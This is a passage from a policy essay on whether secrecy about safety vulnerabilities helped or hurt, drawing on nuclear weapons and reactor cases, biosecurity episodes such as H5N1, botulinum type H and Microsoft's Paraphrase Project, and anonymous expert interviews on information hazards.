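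Secrecy probably slowed these changes, because officials who preferred new missiles to safer old ones did not have to defend that choice to voters who lived near bomber bases. The timing is consistent with this, since Cheney acted within weeks of the newspaper stories, after engineers had argued in private for 16 years. But Glenn's intervention had already reached the cabinet through secret channels, and the end of the Cold War made it much easier to take weapons off alert. Historians can't separate the effects of these three influences, and the publicity may have brought the decision forward by only a few months.

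The seriousness of the danger is also open to dispute. In a parliamentary debate (Hansard, 1991), a British minister pointed out that all three members of the Drell panel had testified that the American stockpile was safe. The panel praised the record since 1968, a period in which no accident had spread plutonium. It objected to avoidable risk, which can exist even when the chance of disaster in any one year is low.

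The panel recommended independent "red teams" that would look for dangers in each weapon and could take disagreements to the defence and energy secretaries. In any dispute, the people who wanted to deploy a weapon would have to prove it safe. The panel kept its assessment of individual weapons classified and did not ask the government to publish its safety analyses. By the mid-1990s, according to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, the government had resolved most of the panel's concerns, partly by retiring old weapons, but had kept the warhead of the Trident II submarine missile, whose design the panel had questioned. Disclosure brought the issue to Congress, which then accepted some of the risk.

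### Two studies of civilian accidents

In 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published WASH-740, a study that estimated the damage from a very severe reactor accident. Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* compares the study's highest estimates with those of an update that Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared in 1964 and 1965, when companies were planning much larger reactors.

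| | 1957 study | 1965 update |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 3,400 | 45,000 |
| Injuries | 43,000 | 100,000 |
| Property damage | $7 billion | $17 billion |

The AEC did not publish the update. Its chairman told the congressional committee that oversaw nuclear power that damage could be substantially greater than the 1957 study had found, but did not give the figures. The omission mattered because Congress was about to renew a law that capped total compensation for an accident at $560 million. The cap would have covered 8% of the property damage in the 1957 estimate and about 3% in the new one. Congress renewed the law in 1965 without raising the cap.

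The AEC had a reasonable objection to publishing the number of deaths on its own, because neither study could establish how likely such an accident was. If 100 reactors each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that killed 45,000 people, the average toll would be 4.5 deaths a year. If the chance were one in 10,000, it would be 450. A reader who knows only that an accident could kill 45,000 people can't tell these situations apart. But this was an argument for publishing the estimate with a clear warning, as the AEC had done in 1957. Internal papers show that officials also worried about the public's reaction and its effect on the industry.

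Critics forced the release of the papers in 1973 by threatening to sue under the Freedom of Information Act. Companies ordered dozens of large reactors during the eight years of silence. Work on safety still continued. In 1966 the AEC's advisory committee pressed for better emergency cooling, and the commission tightened its requirements. In 1972, before the papers came out, the AEC also began a study of the likelihood of severe accidents, and the final version appeared in 1975. The silence clearly deprived Congress and the public of a relevant figure in 1965, but it is much harder to say whether it made any reactor less safe.

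A later dispute involved a real risk that published information would be misused. Nuclear plants keep used fuel in pools of water, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 some independent analysts warned that terrorists might drain a pool and cause a fire. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) thought they had exaggerated the danger. Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to examine the risk. Their committee delivered a classified report in July 2004, then argued with the NRC for months over what the public could read. A public version came out in April 2005.

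The committee concluded that an attack on a pool would be difficult but possible, and that a fire could release a large amount of radioactive material. It recommended spreading the hottest fuel around the pool and installing backup water sprays. It also found that security restrictions were discouraging the NRC from sharing its analyses with the companies that ran the plants. Because those companies would have to make any repairs, secrecy meant to keep information from terrorists was also making it harder to reduce the risk.

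The public version left out details that might have helped an attacker but included the main conclusions and recommendations, so outsiders could argue about policy after nine months instead of waiting decades for declassification. The report's effect is less clear. The NRC had ordered plants to prepare for large fires and explosions in 2002, and it made those orders permanent rules in 2009. It never accepted the critics' main proposal, to move older fuel out of the pools much sooner, and rejected it again in 2014, after the Fukushima accident. No terrorist has attacked a pool, but this does not show that the secrecy worked, because it is possible that nobody was planning an attack.

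### What the records can show about cause

Historians can use dated documents to rule out some explanations. Briefing records show that the Pentagon had been warned about its old weapons, so a lack of warning does not explain why it left them unmodified. Soviet files show that Chernobyl's designers could not have been surprised by how the control rods behaved. Documents are much less useful for judging what people would have done with information they never received.

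The table gives the length of each silence, what ended it and its most likely effect.

| Silence | Length | What ended it | Most likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| American graphite measurement | 5 years | US government history | Delayed German reactor work, but probably did not prevent a bomb |
| True cause of the Leningrad accident | Over 10 years | Chernobyl and later inquiries | Left operators without the reason for a safety rule |
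| Near miss at Goldsboro | 52 years | Freedom of information request | Reduced outside pressure, though senior officials knew |
| WASH-740 update | 8 years | Threat of a lawsuit | Kept a relevant figure out of the 1965 debate; effect on safety unknown |
| Spent-fuel report | 9 months | Negotiated public version | Probably little delay to repairs |

The graphite case is the only one with good evidence that silence deprived an adversary of something useful. It helped that the measurement was difficult, that few laboratories could attempt it, that Germany's scientists made a mistake no outsider corrected, and that the secret had to last only until the end of a war. Few vulnerabilities meet all of these conditions, and a software flaw that several groups find within days meets none of them.

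In the other cases, secrecy also deprived reactor operators, power companies and members of Congress of information they needed, although they had no wish to cause harm. Experts had usually identified a practical improvement years before anyone decided to make it. The organisation that kept the secret would also have had to pay for the repair or admit the mistake.

These cases are a skewed sample because they include only silences that later became public, so they can't show how often silence fails. They show that a useful warning can leave out most of the technical detail. Chernobyl's operators needed to know that a shutdown with too few rods in the core could cause a power surge. The people of North Carolina could have learned, without seeing a drawing of the bomb, that one switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

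## Case histories from biosecurity

The nuclear cases suggest that experts can give a useful warning without technical detail. People in biosecurity usually reply that even a vague warning can be an attention hazard, citing Ayman al-Zawahiri's 1999 message about biological weapons as evidence.

### Al-Qaeda's message

Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, told a colleague that the enemy's worries had drawn al-Qaeda's attention to biological weapons. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control researcher at the University of Maryland, quotes the message in the Institute of Medicine's *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply* (2006), a collection of three workshop papers. He traces al-Qaeda's interest to American alarm about bioterrorism between 1996 and 1998.

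Zawahiri's message is good evidence that attention hazards are real, because he was writing privately to an ally and had no obvious reason to lie about where the idea came from. But it doesn't show that al-Qaeda would otherwise have stayed ignorant. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, and investigators learned that it had also tried to make biological weapons. A group that wanted to kill large numbers of people would probably have noticed that case.

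The message also does not show that the idea led to any deaths. In December 2001 US and allied forces captured papers about the programme in Afghanistan, and Leitenberg later got them declassified. The group had a few journal articles from the 1960s and some handbook pages on botulinum toxin, a nerve poison that bacteria produce. A Pakistani government scientist had supplied photocopies but would not do laboratory work, and Leitenberg saw no sign that anyone else had started any.

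The public concern that caught Zawahiri's attention was also partly mistaken. Leitenberg checked a widely used list of 18 chemical and biological attacks on crops and livestock and found that 11 or 12 were not attacks, including some that were bluffs or false allegations. Articles in leading medical journals stated that Aum Shinrikyo had produced botulinum toxin, although Japanese prosecutors had told a court that the cult failed even to isolate the bacterium. Leitenberg argues that such exaggeration encourages people to try weapons they would otherwise have ignored.

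On this reading, the message supports speaking accurately at least as much as staying silent. An expert who explains that a weapon is much harder to make than politicians claim may deter attackers, provided the expert doesn't also explain how to overcome the difficulties. Because the message concerns loose talk about a whole class of weapons, it is also a poor guide to whether someone who finds a specific weakness should report it to the people who can fix it.

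### The milk supply

In 2002 the US Food and Drug Administration privately told the dairy industry that someone might deliberately contaminate milk with botulinum toxin. Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association described the response in an Institute of Medicine collection. Companies and officials worked on such threats without publicity, and participants sometimes had to sign non-disclosure agreements. Dairies restricted access to their plants, and new seals showed whether anyone had opened a milk tanker in transit.

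The FDA had no authority to order security measures, so it depended on cooperation, which secrecy initially made harder. David Acheson, an FDA official, wrote in the same collection that the government had classified the agency's first detailed studies of weak points in the food supply and so could not readily share them with companies. The FDA then taught companies to do their own studies. The nuclear regulator had similar trouble sharing its analyses with power companies.

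The most important fix was a change to pasteurisation, the heating that kills germs in milk and also destroys much of the toxin. In a June 2005 critique on the Federation of American Scientists website, Leitenberg and George Smith cited an internal document indicating that processors had quietly made the heating stronger about a year earlier, roughly two years after the private warning. The law did not require the change, so its reach depended on how many processors chose to make it.

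Lawrence Wein of Stanford University's business school and Yifan Liu, a graduate student, had built a mathematical model of such an attack, which estimated that there could be hundreds of thousands of victims. For the effect of heating on the toxin, they relied on a published study of other foods. Government scientists had tested milk itself in the 1950s, and others had tested it more recently. Both sets of results suggested that pasteurisation worked much better than the model assumed, but neither was public. Detlefsen, who thought the model badly flawed, acknowledged "in fairness to Wein" that the results had not been available.

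After the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) accepted the paper, an official at the US health department asked the academy on 27 May 2005 not to publish it, calling it a "road map for terrorists". The journal agreed to a delay, but journalists already had advance copies, and on 30 May Wein described the conclusions in the New York Times. The paper came out on 28 June, after a delay of four weeks (McCook, *PNAS publishes bioterror paper, after all*). The delay therefore did little to contain the alarm, but it kept most readers from checking the paper's assumptions.

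Detlefsen argued that scientists should not publish information that could help someone hurt people unless publication is necessary. He rejected the common defence that terrorists already know such things, because a warning may also reach disturbed people and copycats who don't. He also counted needless fear as a harm, citing a 1989 television report about Alar, a chemical farmers sprayed on apples, that led frightened parents to throw out apple juice. He wanted scientists and security officials to vet sensitive papers together before publication. His concern about attackers may well have been sincere, but dairies lose money when people stop buying milk, so he also had a commercial reason to favour silence.

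Bruce Alberts, the academy's president, defended publication in an accompanying editorial. He argued that the paper could help defenders anticipate an attack and limit the damage, and that open publication lets other scientists challenge a result. Government officials had told the academy at a meeting on 7 June how much pasteurisation had improved, so Alberts added that the country seemed considerably safer than Wein and Liu had calculated, but the journal printed their paper unchanged.

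Leitenberg thought the main problem was that the model was wrong, and that the argument about secrecy missed this. He knew of only two cases since 1945 of anyone deliberately putting a germ or toxin into the American food supply, and he thought Wein had greatly overestimated what a terrorist could produce. Wein and Liu acknowledged large uncertainty about three of the quantities in their model. Leitenberg put the uncertainty at a factor of 1,000 or more for each, which meant the true toll might be a billionth of their estimate.

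A billionth is the extreme case, in which all three errors are in the same direction. Independent errors partly cancel, and the usual rule for combining them gives a factor of about 150,000, which could still reduce half a million deaths to about three.

Leitenberg also reported that Wein had heard about the change to pasteurisation from people at his earlier briefings. If so, secrecy doesn't fully explain why the paper left it out. But openness did not lead to a quick correction. Alberts had mentioned that other scientists, meaning Leitenberg and Smith, were planning to publish challenges. PNAS told them it had no letters section and would consider only a full scientific article. The New York Times and the Washington Post declined their critique, and *Nature* did not reply.

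The industry could probably have prevented much of the alarm by releasing a short summary of the unpublished tests. Knowing that ordinary processing destroys most of a poison hardly helps a poisoner and may discourage one. A full report might have been riskier, since it could show how much of the toxin survives. Nobody is known to have attacked the milk supply before or after 2005, but such attacks are so rare that this is weak evidence for either policy.

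### H5N1 influenza

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it does not spread easily between people. In 2011 two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) altered it so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. The results suggested that the virus might be able to cause a human pandemic, a danger that no company or agency could simply fix.

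In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked the teams and their journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Flu researchers and health agencies in countries with H5N1 outbreaks had good reason to see those details, but officials had no system for giving them access. Board member David Relman later wrote that the lack of any way to limit distribution, other than classification, had "confounded policy makers", according to *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, a news article from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

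Most participants in the debate had not seen the papers, and some of the alarm rested on a misunderstanding. Many people thought Fouchier's virus was both contagious and highly lethal in ferrets. In February 2012 he explained that the ferrets that caught it through the air had not died. In March the board heard from both teams, read revised manuscripts and reversed its advice. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The papers appeared in full in May and June.

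The vote suggests that the clarifications mattered but did not convince everyone. The delay of about six months gave officials time to think, although it could hardly have stopped a capable laboratory that knew from Fouchier's talk in Malta that the experiment was possible. No one has traced an outbreak or an attack to the papers. Publication also let surveillance laboratories look for the same mutations in wild viruses. It is hard to say how much this has helped, since H5N1 has not caused a pandemic.

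### From publication to prohibition

The US government has since shifted its focus from what scientists may publish to which experiments they may do. In March 2012, while the board was still considering the papers, the government told its agencies to review the research they funded on certain dangerous pathogens. In October 2014 the Obama administration suspended funding for some gain-of-function studies, which give a pathogen new or stronger properties. The pause ended in 2017, when officials began reviewing such proposals case by case. A broader policy followed in 2024. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research and to write stricter rules.

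Officials approved the resulting policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 20 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous, for example by helping it spread, and could seriously harm society. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes that earlier oversight relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new rules focus on what the research could lead to. Borderline projects need a recommendation from an independent review body, which should normally come within 90 days. Scientists who may have accidentally done prohibited work must stop and tell their funding agency within 24 hours.

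The rules on publication are much looser. Institutions must avoid releasing information that would compromise national security. Authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks about them, and editors "could consider" stricter review of risky papers. The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person on a US list of concern.

Under these rules, US agencies would almost certainly refuse to fund the two H5N1 experiments today. That would avoid the decision about whether to publish the results, but nobody would learn anything from the experiments either. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban would make it harder for the country to deal with infectious diseases and future outbreaks.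 The society's chief strategy officer wanted the government to spend more on safe laboratories and training instead.

CIDRAP reported in July that the rules would start in mid-November. The U.S. Government policy gives agencies until mid-January 2027 to issue their own guidance. Until that guidance is issued and the review body exists, the 2025 suspension also covers the borderline projects that the new system might allow.

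### Botulinum "type H"

In October 2013, Stephen Arnon and colleagues at the California Department of Public Health reported a botulinum toxin from bacteria that had infected a baby. They described it as the first new type in more than 40 years and called it type H. Their tests had found no antitoxin that worked against it, so they kept its sequence secret and planned to release the sequence only when an effective antitoxin existed. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* agreed to this plan.

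The California department at first told reporters that federal agencies had asked for this decision. NPR (2014) found that the agencies had made no such request, and the department apologised for the error. One federal official had written to Arnon that the government never meant to stop him from publishing the discovery.

The officials wanted a sample of the bacteria so they could test the government's stockpile of antitoxins against the new toxin. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for it in 2011. An army scientist who attended a meeting in May 2012 said that everyone there from the government seemed to be asking for it. That September, an NIH biodefence official wrote to Arnon that he had run out of ways to persuade him and was ready to "declare defeat". The CDC did not receive the strain until January 2014.

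Other scientists were also unsuccessful. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School asked for just part of the sequence, which would have helped laboratories recognise the toxin in patients. He told NPR that Arnon suggested he search the internet for Iran and botulinum toxin, apparently to show him who might misuse the information. Rummel already suspected that type H was only a hybrid of known types. The journal's editors said they had expected Arnon's group to share the strain and data with reputable scientists, but they had evidently done nothing to ensure it.

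The threat soon looked smaller once other scientists could study the strain. In GBH's *Worries about unusual botulinum toxin prove unfounded* (2014), Robert Tauxe of the CDC said in December that the strain did not appear to pose a new threat. FDA scientists published the sequence that month because the CDC's early results had reassured them. The full study followed in June 2015. CIDRAP reported that the toxin was indeed a hybrid and that an existing antitoxin completely blocked it. Susan Maslanka, who led the study, guessed that the California team had used an older and perhaps weaker antitoxin.

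The CDC reached its reassuring view within 11 months of receiving the strain. If it had received the strain at the end of 2011 and worked at the same speed, it would have reached that view by about November 2012, almost a year before the California team announced an untreatable toxin. Withholding the sequence was a defensible precaution for people who believed no treatment existed. Withholding the strain from the government's own laboratories is much harder to defend, because it delayed the test that could have shown whether the precaution was necessary.

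Fouchier, whose own paper had caused the H5N1 dispute, argued in Scientific American that Arnon's group should have waited until an antitoxin was ready and then published everything. He pointed out that other laboratories could not use the incomplete papers to recognise the new strain. One of the journal's reviewers had also recommended waiting a year or two. Waiting would have avoided a public scare, but it would have left doctors without a warning if the toxin really had been untreatable.

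Paul Keim, a geneticist and former chair of the biosecurity advisory board, was more favourable. He praised the California team for thinking about misuse and the journal for publishing the warning without the sequence. But he thought the team should have shared the strain sooner and given other researchers the sequence in confidence. To stop scientists from using security as an excuse to hold back competitors, he suggested that a neutral third party could control access, or that secrecy could end on a fixed date.

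No patient is known to have suffered because of the delay, and nobody is known to have tried to make the toxin. Withholding the sequence probably prevented little harm, because the stockpile already contained a treatment. But in 2013 people without the strain could not have known this, and those who had it were relying on a misleading test.

### The Paraphrase Project

In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann asked whether AI could defeat the software that screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences. They used AI tools to produce thousands of redesigned versions of a known toxin. They aimed to change the protein's sequence but keep its function, much as a paraphrase changes a sentence's words but keeps its meaning, so they called the work the Paraphrase Project. Nearly all the redesigned versions passed the screening.

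The first readers of the results included a biosecurity official from the US National Security Council. He advised Horvitz not to distribute the paper, according to *Preventing the next bioweapon*, an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. Horvitz's team then had to tell enough people to get the flaw fixed. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how they worked with the leaders of two large DNA companies, developers of screening software and Microsoft's cybersecurity experts. They also decided that anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to join the discussion. Lewis and colleagues similarly advise considering what people could find out for themselves.

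The partners worked in confidence for ten months on ways to test and repair the software. In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz wrote that companies around the world had adopted the resulting patches, and that the team had delayed publication until the patches were in wide use. The project took about two years, and *Science* published the paper on 2 October 2025.

The risk of keeping the flaw secret for ten months depended on how quickly others would have found it. The exposure model's invented rate of 1% a month gives about a 10% chance of rediscovery in that time. The rate estimated from duplicate reports about Samba, 13.5% a month, gives a 74% chance. The higher rate may be closer to the truth, because the AI tools were openly available. But anyone who found the flaw would still have needed a laboratory and considerable skill to do harm with it, whereas a software attacker may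 need only a computer.

The team found it harder to decide what to publish. It consulted government agencies and biosecurity organisations for weeks. Some people wanted full openness, so that others could check the work and build on it, and some wanted much less. *Science* rejected the first version because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce. Horvitz told *The Tech* that this didn't surprise him, since the team wanted to prevent attackers from reproducing the designs.

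The solution was tiered access. Anyone can read the paper, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds the more sensitive data and code. Researchers who want them must say who they are, where they work and what they plan to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved researchers sign an agreement before they receive anything. IBBIS sorts the material by hazard level and can release material when the danger has passed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS can't continue.

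This is close to what Keim had proposed after type H. It lets other scientists challenge the results, and the original authors can't refuse a rival by themselves. But IBBIS is not completely independent of the project. One of its staff contributed to the research and Microsoft pays for the system, so a critic who was refused access might want someone else to review the decision.

The repair also has gaps. The patched software caught almost all of the redesigned sequences that the team thought could be hazardous. It doesn't help at companies that don't screen their orders, and better AI tools may require new patches. Nobody made any of the proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. Making them would have answered that question, but it would also have created the kind of proteins the project was meant to keep out of circulation. The original flaw may therefore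 have been less dangerous than it looked, and the few sequences that still pass may be harmless.

### Errors that silence hid

The table compares the five episodes.

| Episode | Who was told in private | What changed | What most people did not know | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Qaeda's message | Nobody, because the concern was public | Al-Qaeda took an interest in biological weapons | How hard the weapons are to make | No known attack |
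| Milk supply | Dairy companies | Stronger pasteurisation and better security | Tests on milk contradicted the model | Public alarm |
| H5N1 | Advisory board and journals | No direct fix, but stricter research rules over time | Ferrets infected through the air had survived | Delay of about six months |
| Type H | Federal agencies, which lacked the strain | The treatment already existed | An existing antitoxin worked | Delay of over two years in testing it |
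| Paraphrase Project | DNA companies, software developers and officials | Better screening software | Whether the proteins would be toxic, which is still unknown | None known |

Private warnings led to repairs in the milk and Paraphrase cases, where a fairly small number of companies could act without the public's help. Neither repair required publication, although most of the people who report that the repairs worked took part in them. In the type H case, telling officials was not enough because they also needed the bacteria.

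In the milk, H5N1 and type H cases, the missing information was reassuring. At Chernobyl, by contrast, Soviet secrecy made a reactor look safer than it was. A biologist who announces a danger but withholds the evidence may leave the public more frightened than the facts justify, because critics can't easily show that the danger is exaggerated. Officials may then spend money on the wrong threat.

These three cases may not be typical. Experts can safely reveal that a threat was exaggerated, so false alarms tend to become public, while silence about a real danger may last for decades. Relman told CIDRAP in 2013 that he knew of no definite earlier case in which life scientists had withheld a result for security reasons, but imagined it had happened fairly often.

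## What practitioners say silence does to policy

People who work in biosecurity say that when experts stay silent about vulnerabilities, officials can't pay to fix problems they haven't heard of, and the few people who know the secrets gain influence over everyone else. Outsiders can't check claims about the danger, and newcomers struggle to learn which problems matter. But practitioners also say that discretion can keep companies and foreign governments willing to cooperate.

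### Eleven anonymous experts

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, asked more than a dozen biosecurity experts about disputes in their field. *Anonymous answers* (Franz and Alexanian, 2024) contains 11 of their replies about information hazards. The experts were all at least mid-career and included government policymakers, grantmakers, and researchers from universities and companies. 80,000 Hours chose people it considered trustworthy and established, and offered them anonymity so that they would speak candidly about disagreements that can become contentious.

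At one extreme, Expert 11 would disclose information publicly only when that is absolutely necessary to reach the intended audience. Expert 11 worries most about attention hazards and is careful even with some broad categories of threat. At the other extreme, Expert 7 thinks people who hold many such secrets should be much less cautious, and is usually unimpressed when told one.

Most of the others held positions in between. Expert 1 wants open discussion of threats but no recipes, and would not publicise the genetic sequences of new pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Expert 6 would give national security officials the details and other biosecurity specialists a more general account, and might not mention misuse to the public at all. Before sharing information, Expert 10 asks whether it is needed to prompt action, and whether the listener has the power to act and can be discreet.

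Four of the 11 clearly favoured wider sharing, but this is weak evidence about the field as a whole. The sample was not random, and even with a random sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere from about 11% to 69%. *Virologist Opinions*, an interview study from 2024, gives a fuller account of selection. It reports that the researchers approached 84 people and interviewed 21, and it explains what happened with the other 63.

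Interviews like these also put the case for secrecy at a disadvantage. An expert who thinks silence has done harm can describe the frustration freely, but one who thinks it prevented an attack may be unable to give the best example. Because everyone interviewed was well established, the series also leaves out people who gave up on the field early. The testimony can show how silence might affect policy, but not how often it does or whether any particular fix would have come sooner without it.

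### Two security cultures

After about a year in biosecurity, Kaufman compared the field with computer security, which he knew from working as a software engineer. Computer security researchers publish detailed accounts of how they found a flaw so that others can find similar ones. They try to break any new system they come across, and if someone tells them they don't need to know something, they try to work it out. Kaufman thinks this culture has been tremendously good for computer security but would be bad for biosecurity.

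He gives other reasons besides the lack of a vendor. Programmers who read about a flaw can avoid repeating it in new software, and users can often protect themselves cheaply, but protecting people from a new biological threat could be extremely expensive.

To show why restraint might make sense, Kaufman imagines a world where computer security never developed as a field. Driverless cars and robot surgeons run on software as insecure as early email programs, and nobody remembers how any of it works. A determined attacker could cause immense destruction, but the people with the necessary skills choose to do other things. If researchers suddenly began publishing attacks, the result would be disastrous. He thinks biology is in a similar position and that the caution he sees there is about right.

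Kaufman's analogy is a good argument against publishing methods of attack, but it leaves out how the imaginary world would become safer. Somebody would have to persuade governments to pay for new software, preferably before the skills needed for an attack became common. Because biology has no vendor, the details are more dangerous to publish, and more officials and funders need to know that a problem exists. He accepts that silence slows people's work and makes it harder to compare priorities, because they can't discuss their worst fears.

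### Officials who cannot fund a fix

Expert 9 made the same point about government from experience. After scientists made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA, the expert concluded that the danger of someone making smallpox this way was getting too little attention, although policies existed that could reduce it. Such weaknesses "usually don't fix themselves", so the expert favoured publicising them in measured language and pointing to solutions.

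Expert 9 also argued that this gives attackers little help, because those with enough skill can read the scientific literature themselves and the rest couldn't use the idea. This argument leaves out the people in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", who could carry out an idea but would not have thought of it. It is stronger for a general warning than for a specific method.

Secrecy can also keep information from people whose job is to prevent misuse. According to Expert 5, the US government gives companies that screen DNA orders only some of the sequences it considers dangerous. Their staff may therefore approve an order that an official would have stopped. Expert 5 considered this probably the best argument against restricting information. SecureDNA, a screening system, may reduce the problem by using cryptography to check orders without revealing the list of dangerous sequences to the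 company or the full order to anyone else. But staff who can't see the list still have little help in judging a borderline order.

Some researchers would tell officials but don't know how. Expert 2, who works in government, can take a concern directly to policymakers, but thinks academics need a safe way to do the same. Legal risk may also discourage them. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), workshop participants said that without some protection from liability, organisations may have strong reasons to suppress information about risks.

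In December 2024, a group of scientists that included two Nobel laureates warned publicly in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade many immune defences. These hypothetical organisms would be built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. Members of the group wrote in Think Global Health that the technology was at least a decade away and that some of them had spent years working towards it. The long delay made disclosure unusually safe, because attackers could do little with the warning in the near term, while funders and well-meaning scientists could stop helping to develop the technology. Deciding whether to disclose is much harder for an expert who finds a weakness that someone could exploit next month.

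### Secrets, money and influence

Expert 7 said a small number of people had used concern about information hazards to gain a lot of power in biosecurity. The expert liked most of them but did not think they deserved that much trust, because they made too many mistakes on subjects where outsiders could check their work.

*How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* criticizes biosecurity work in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its author, Nadia, wrote that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, effectively controlled all the movement's efforts to bring people into biosecurity. The funder's staff were very cautious and too busy to explain their thinking to everyone in person, so junior people deferred to conclusions they couldn't examine. Nadia held a scholarship from Open Philanthropy, which gave her a reason to soften the criticism.

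The best defence of gatekeeping is that a single mistake can be permanent. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* points out that one well-meaning scientist can release dangerous technical information that cannot be taken back, and that even citing public information makes it easier to find. The unilateralist's curse is another reason for newcomers to consult others before speaking. But Bostrom and colleagues recommended deferring to what the whole group would decide, which may differ from what its main funder prefers. The danger of releasing a method is also a weak reason to keep a funder's general strategy private.

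A grantmaker at another organisation, Effective Giving, replied to Nadia that information hazards were only one cause of the secrecy. Writing things up also takes time, and funders worry about public relations and their dealings with future donors. The grantmaker thought these other obstacles would be easier to overcome. Open Philanthropy has since become more open about its strategy. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, the head of its biosecurity programme, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, set out a plan for reducing the risk of the worst biological catastrophes.

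It is hard to say how much of Open Philanthropy's influence came from secrecy, because a major funder would have a lot of power in a small field even if it published everything. The critics and defenders also know each other, so when several of them make the same observation, they may have learned it from one another. Snyder-Beattie co-wrote the paper on information hazards with Lewis. Bakerlee worked at Open Philanthropy and wrote the guidance for newcomers with Alexanian, who commented on a draft of Nadia's post and worked on the anonymous interviews.

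### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Expert 7 suspected that other people's ideas about the most likely attacks contained severe mistakes, but couldn't identify them without seeing the reasoning. Expert 3 thought secrecy led people to overestimate some risks and underestimate others, and led some to doubt that catastrophic biological risks were real. People can keep overestimating a risk when the reassuring evidence is private, as in the milk dispute, or underestimating it when the alarming evidence is private, as with the AEC's unpublished accident study.

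AI has added to the problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers who test whether AI helps people make biological or chemical weapons could break security laws or treaties, so they often test harmless tasks instead. Much of the relevant data is also classified. The size of the risk is therefore very uncertain, and people can be either too alarmed or too complacent about it.

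Nadia used protective equipment as an example of how silence can hurt policy. High-end powered respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost $40 billion at $500 each. They last about five years, so replacing them would cost roughly $8 billion a year, not counting storage. A finance minister would want to know why cheaper masks weren't enough, and a full answer might involve the threats that advocates won't discuss. One of Nadia's mentors said that advocacy without full reasons was making others suspicious and had already begun to cause a backlash.

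A commenter with experience of policy advocacy thought this problem was smaller than it looked. The commenter argued that natural pandemics are reason enough to stockpile basic equipment, that the risk of laboratory accidents can justify developing better equipment, and that only a few proposals depend on discussing deliberate attacks. This is probably right about whether to have a stockpile, but its size and quality depend on which danger the government is preparing for. If officials hear only about natural outbreaks, they may reasonably buy equipment that would fail in a deliberate attack, the case the advocates fear most.

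### What newcomers are not told

Before the Covid-19 pandemic, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish complained that someone could end a discussion among effective altruists by crying "Info hazard!" without giving a reason, since the reason might itself be hazardous. They accepted that some ideas were dangerous to spread, and much of their post explains how. But they objected that people shut down conversations even about information that was already public. They feared that these conversations would then move to forums with no rules, and that talented people would see little sign of serious work and choose another field.

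Gregory Lewis replied under the post that information hazards were often not the main reason for discretion. Biosecurity is a mature field with powerful interests and many political sensitivities, and a newcomer can do damage with a clumsy remark about even a fairly safe subject. Lewis had several degrees and about five years in medicine and public health, but he had much less experience than most people at the expert meetings he attended, and he often found that others were already trying his ideas. In his view, newcomers learn most by gaining experience and earning the trust of people already in the field.

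One of the post's authors found this largely persuasive but described several discussions that had ended too early. The author wrote that some effective altruists understood the idea of an information hazard better than they understood biology. If Lewis is right that political sensitivity explains much of the silence, people should give that as the reason. A newcomer who hears that a subject is diplomatically awkward, rather than only that it is hazardous, can ask a better question or find a better place to ask it.

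Others have described how silence affects people's work. Expert 3 found it surprisingly hard to learn what problem the field was trying to solve. A researcher who commented on Nadia's draft said that junior people focused on a few approved ideas, such as protective equipment and germ-killing ultraviolet light, and neglected other promising defences.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a way to make people who withhold information give their reasons without revealing the hazard. A committee with at least one independent member would record who might misuse the information, how much harm could result and whether a partial release would be safe. This record would stay private, but a public log would state what kind of material the committee withheld, who signed the decision and when they would review it. The log could draw attention to dangerous work, so it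 suits subjects that attackers already know about better than weaknesses they don't know exist. The process would also be too cumbersome for most conversations.

### The H5N1 board and its missing experts

A closed review can leave out people with relevant knowledge. Kathleen Vogel of Cornell University studied how the US biosecurity advisory board handled the H5N1 papers. She reported in the Belfer Center's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* (2014) that key intelligence units that assess biological threats had no access to the manuscripts or the board's discussions. The board brought in the intelligence community only after making its first recommendations.

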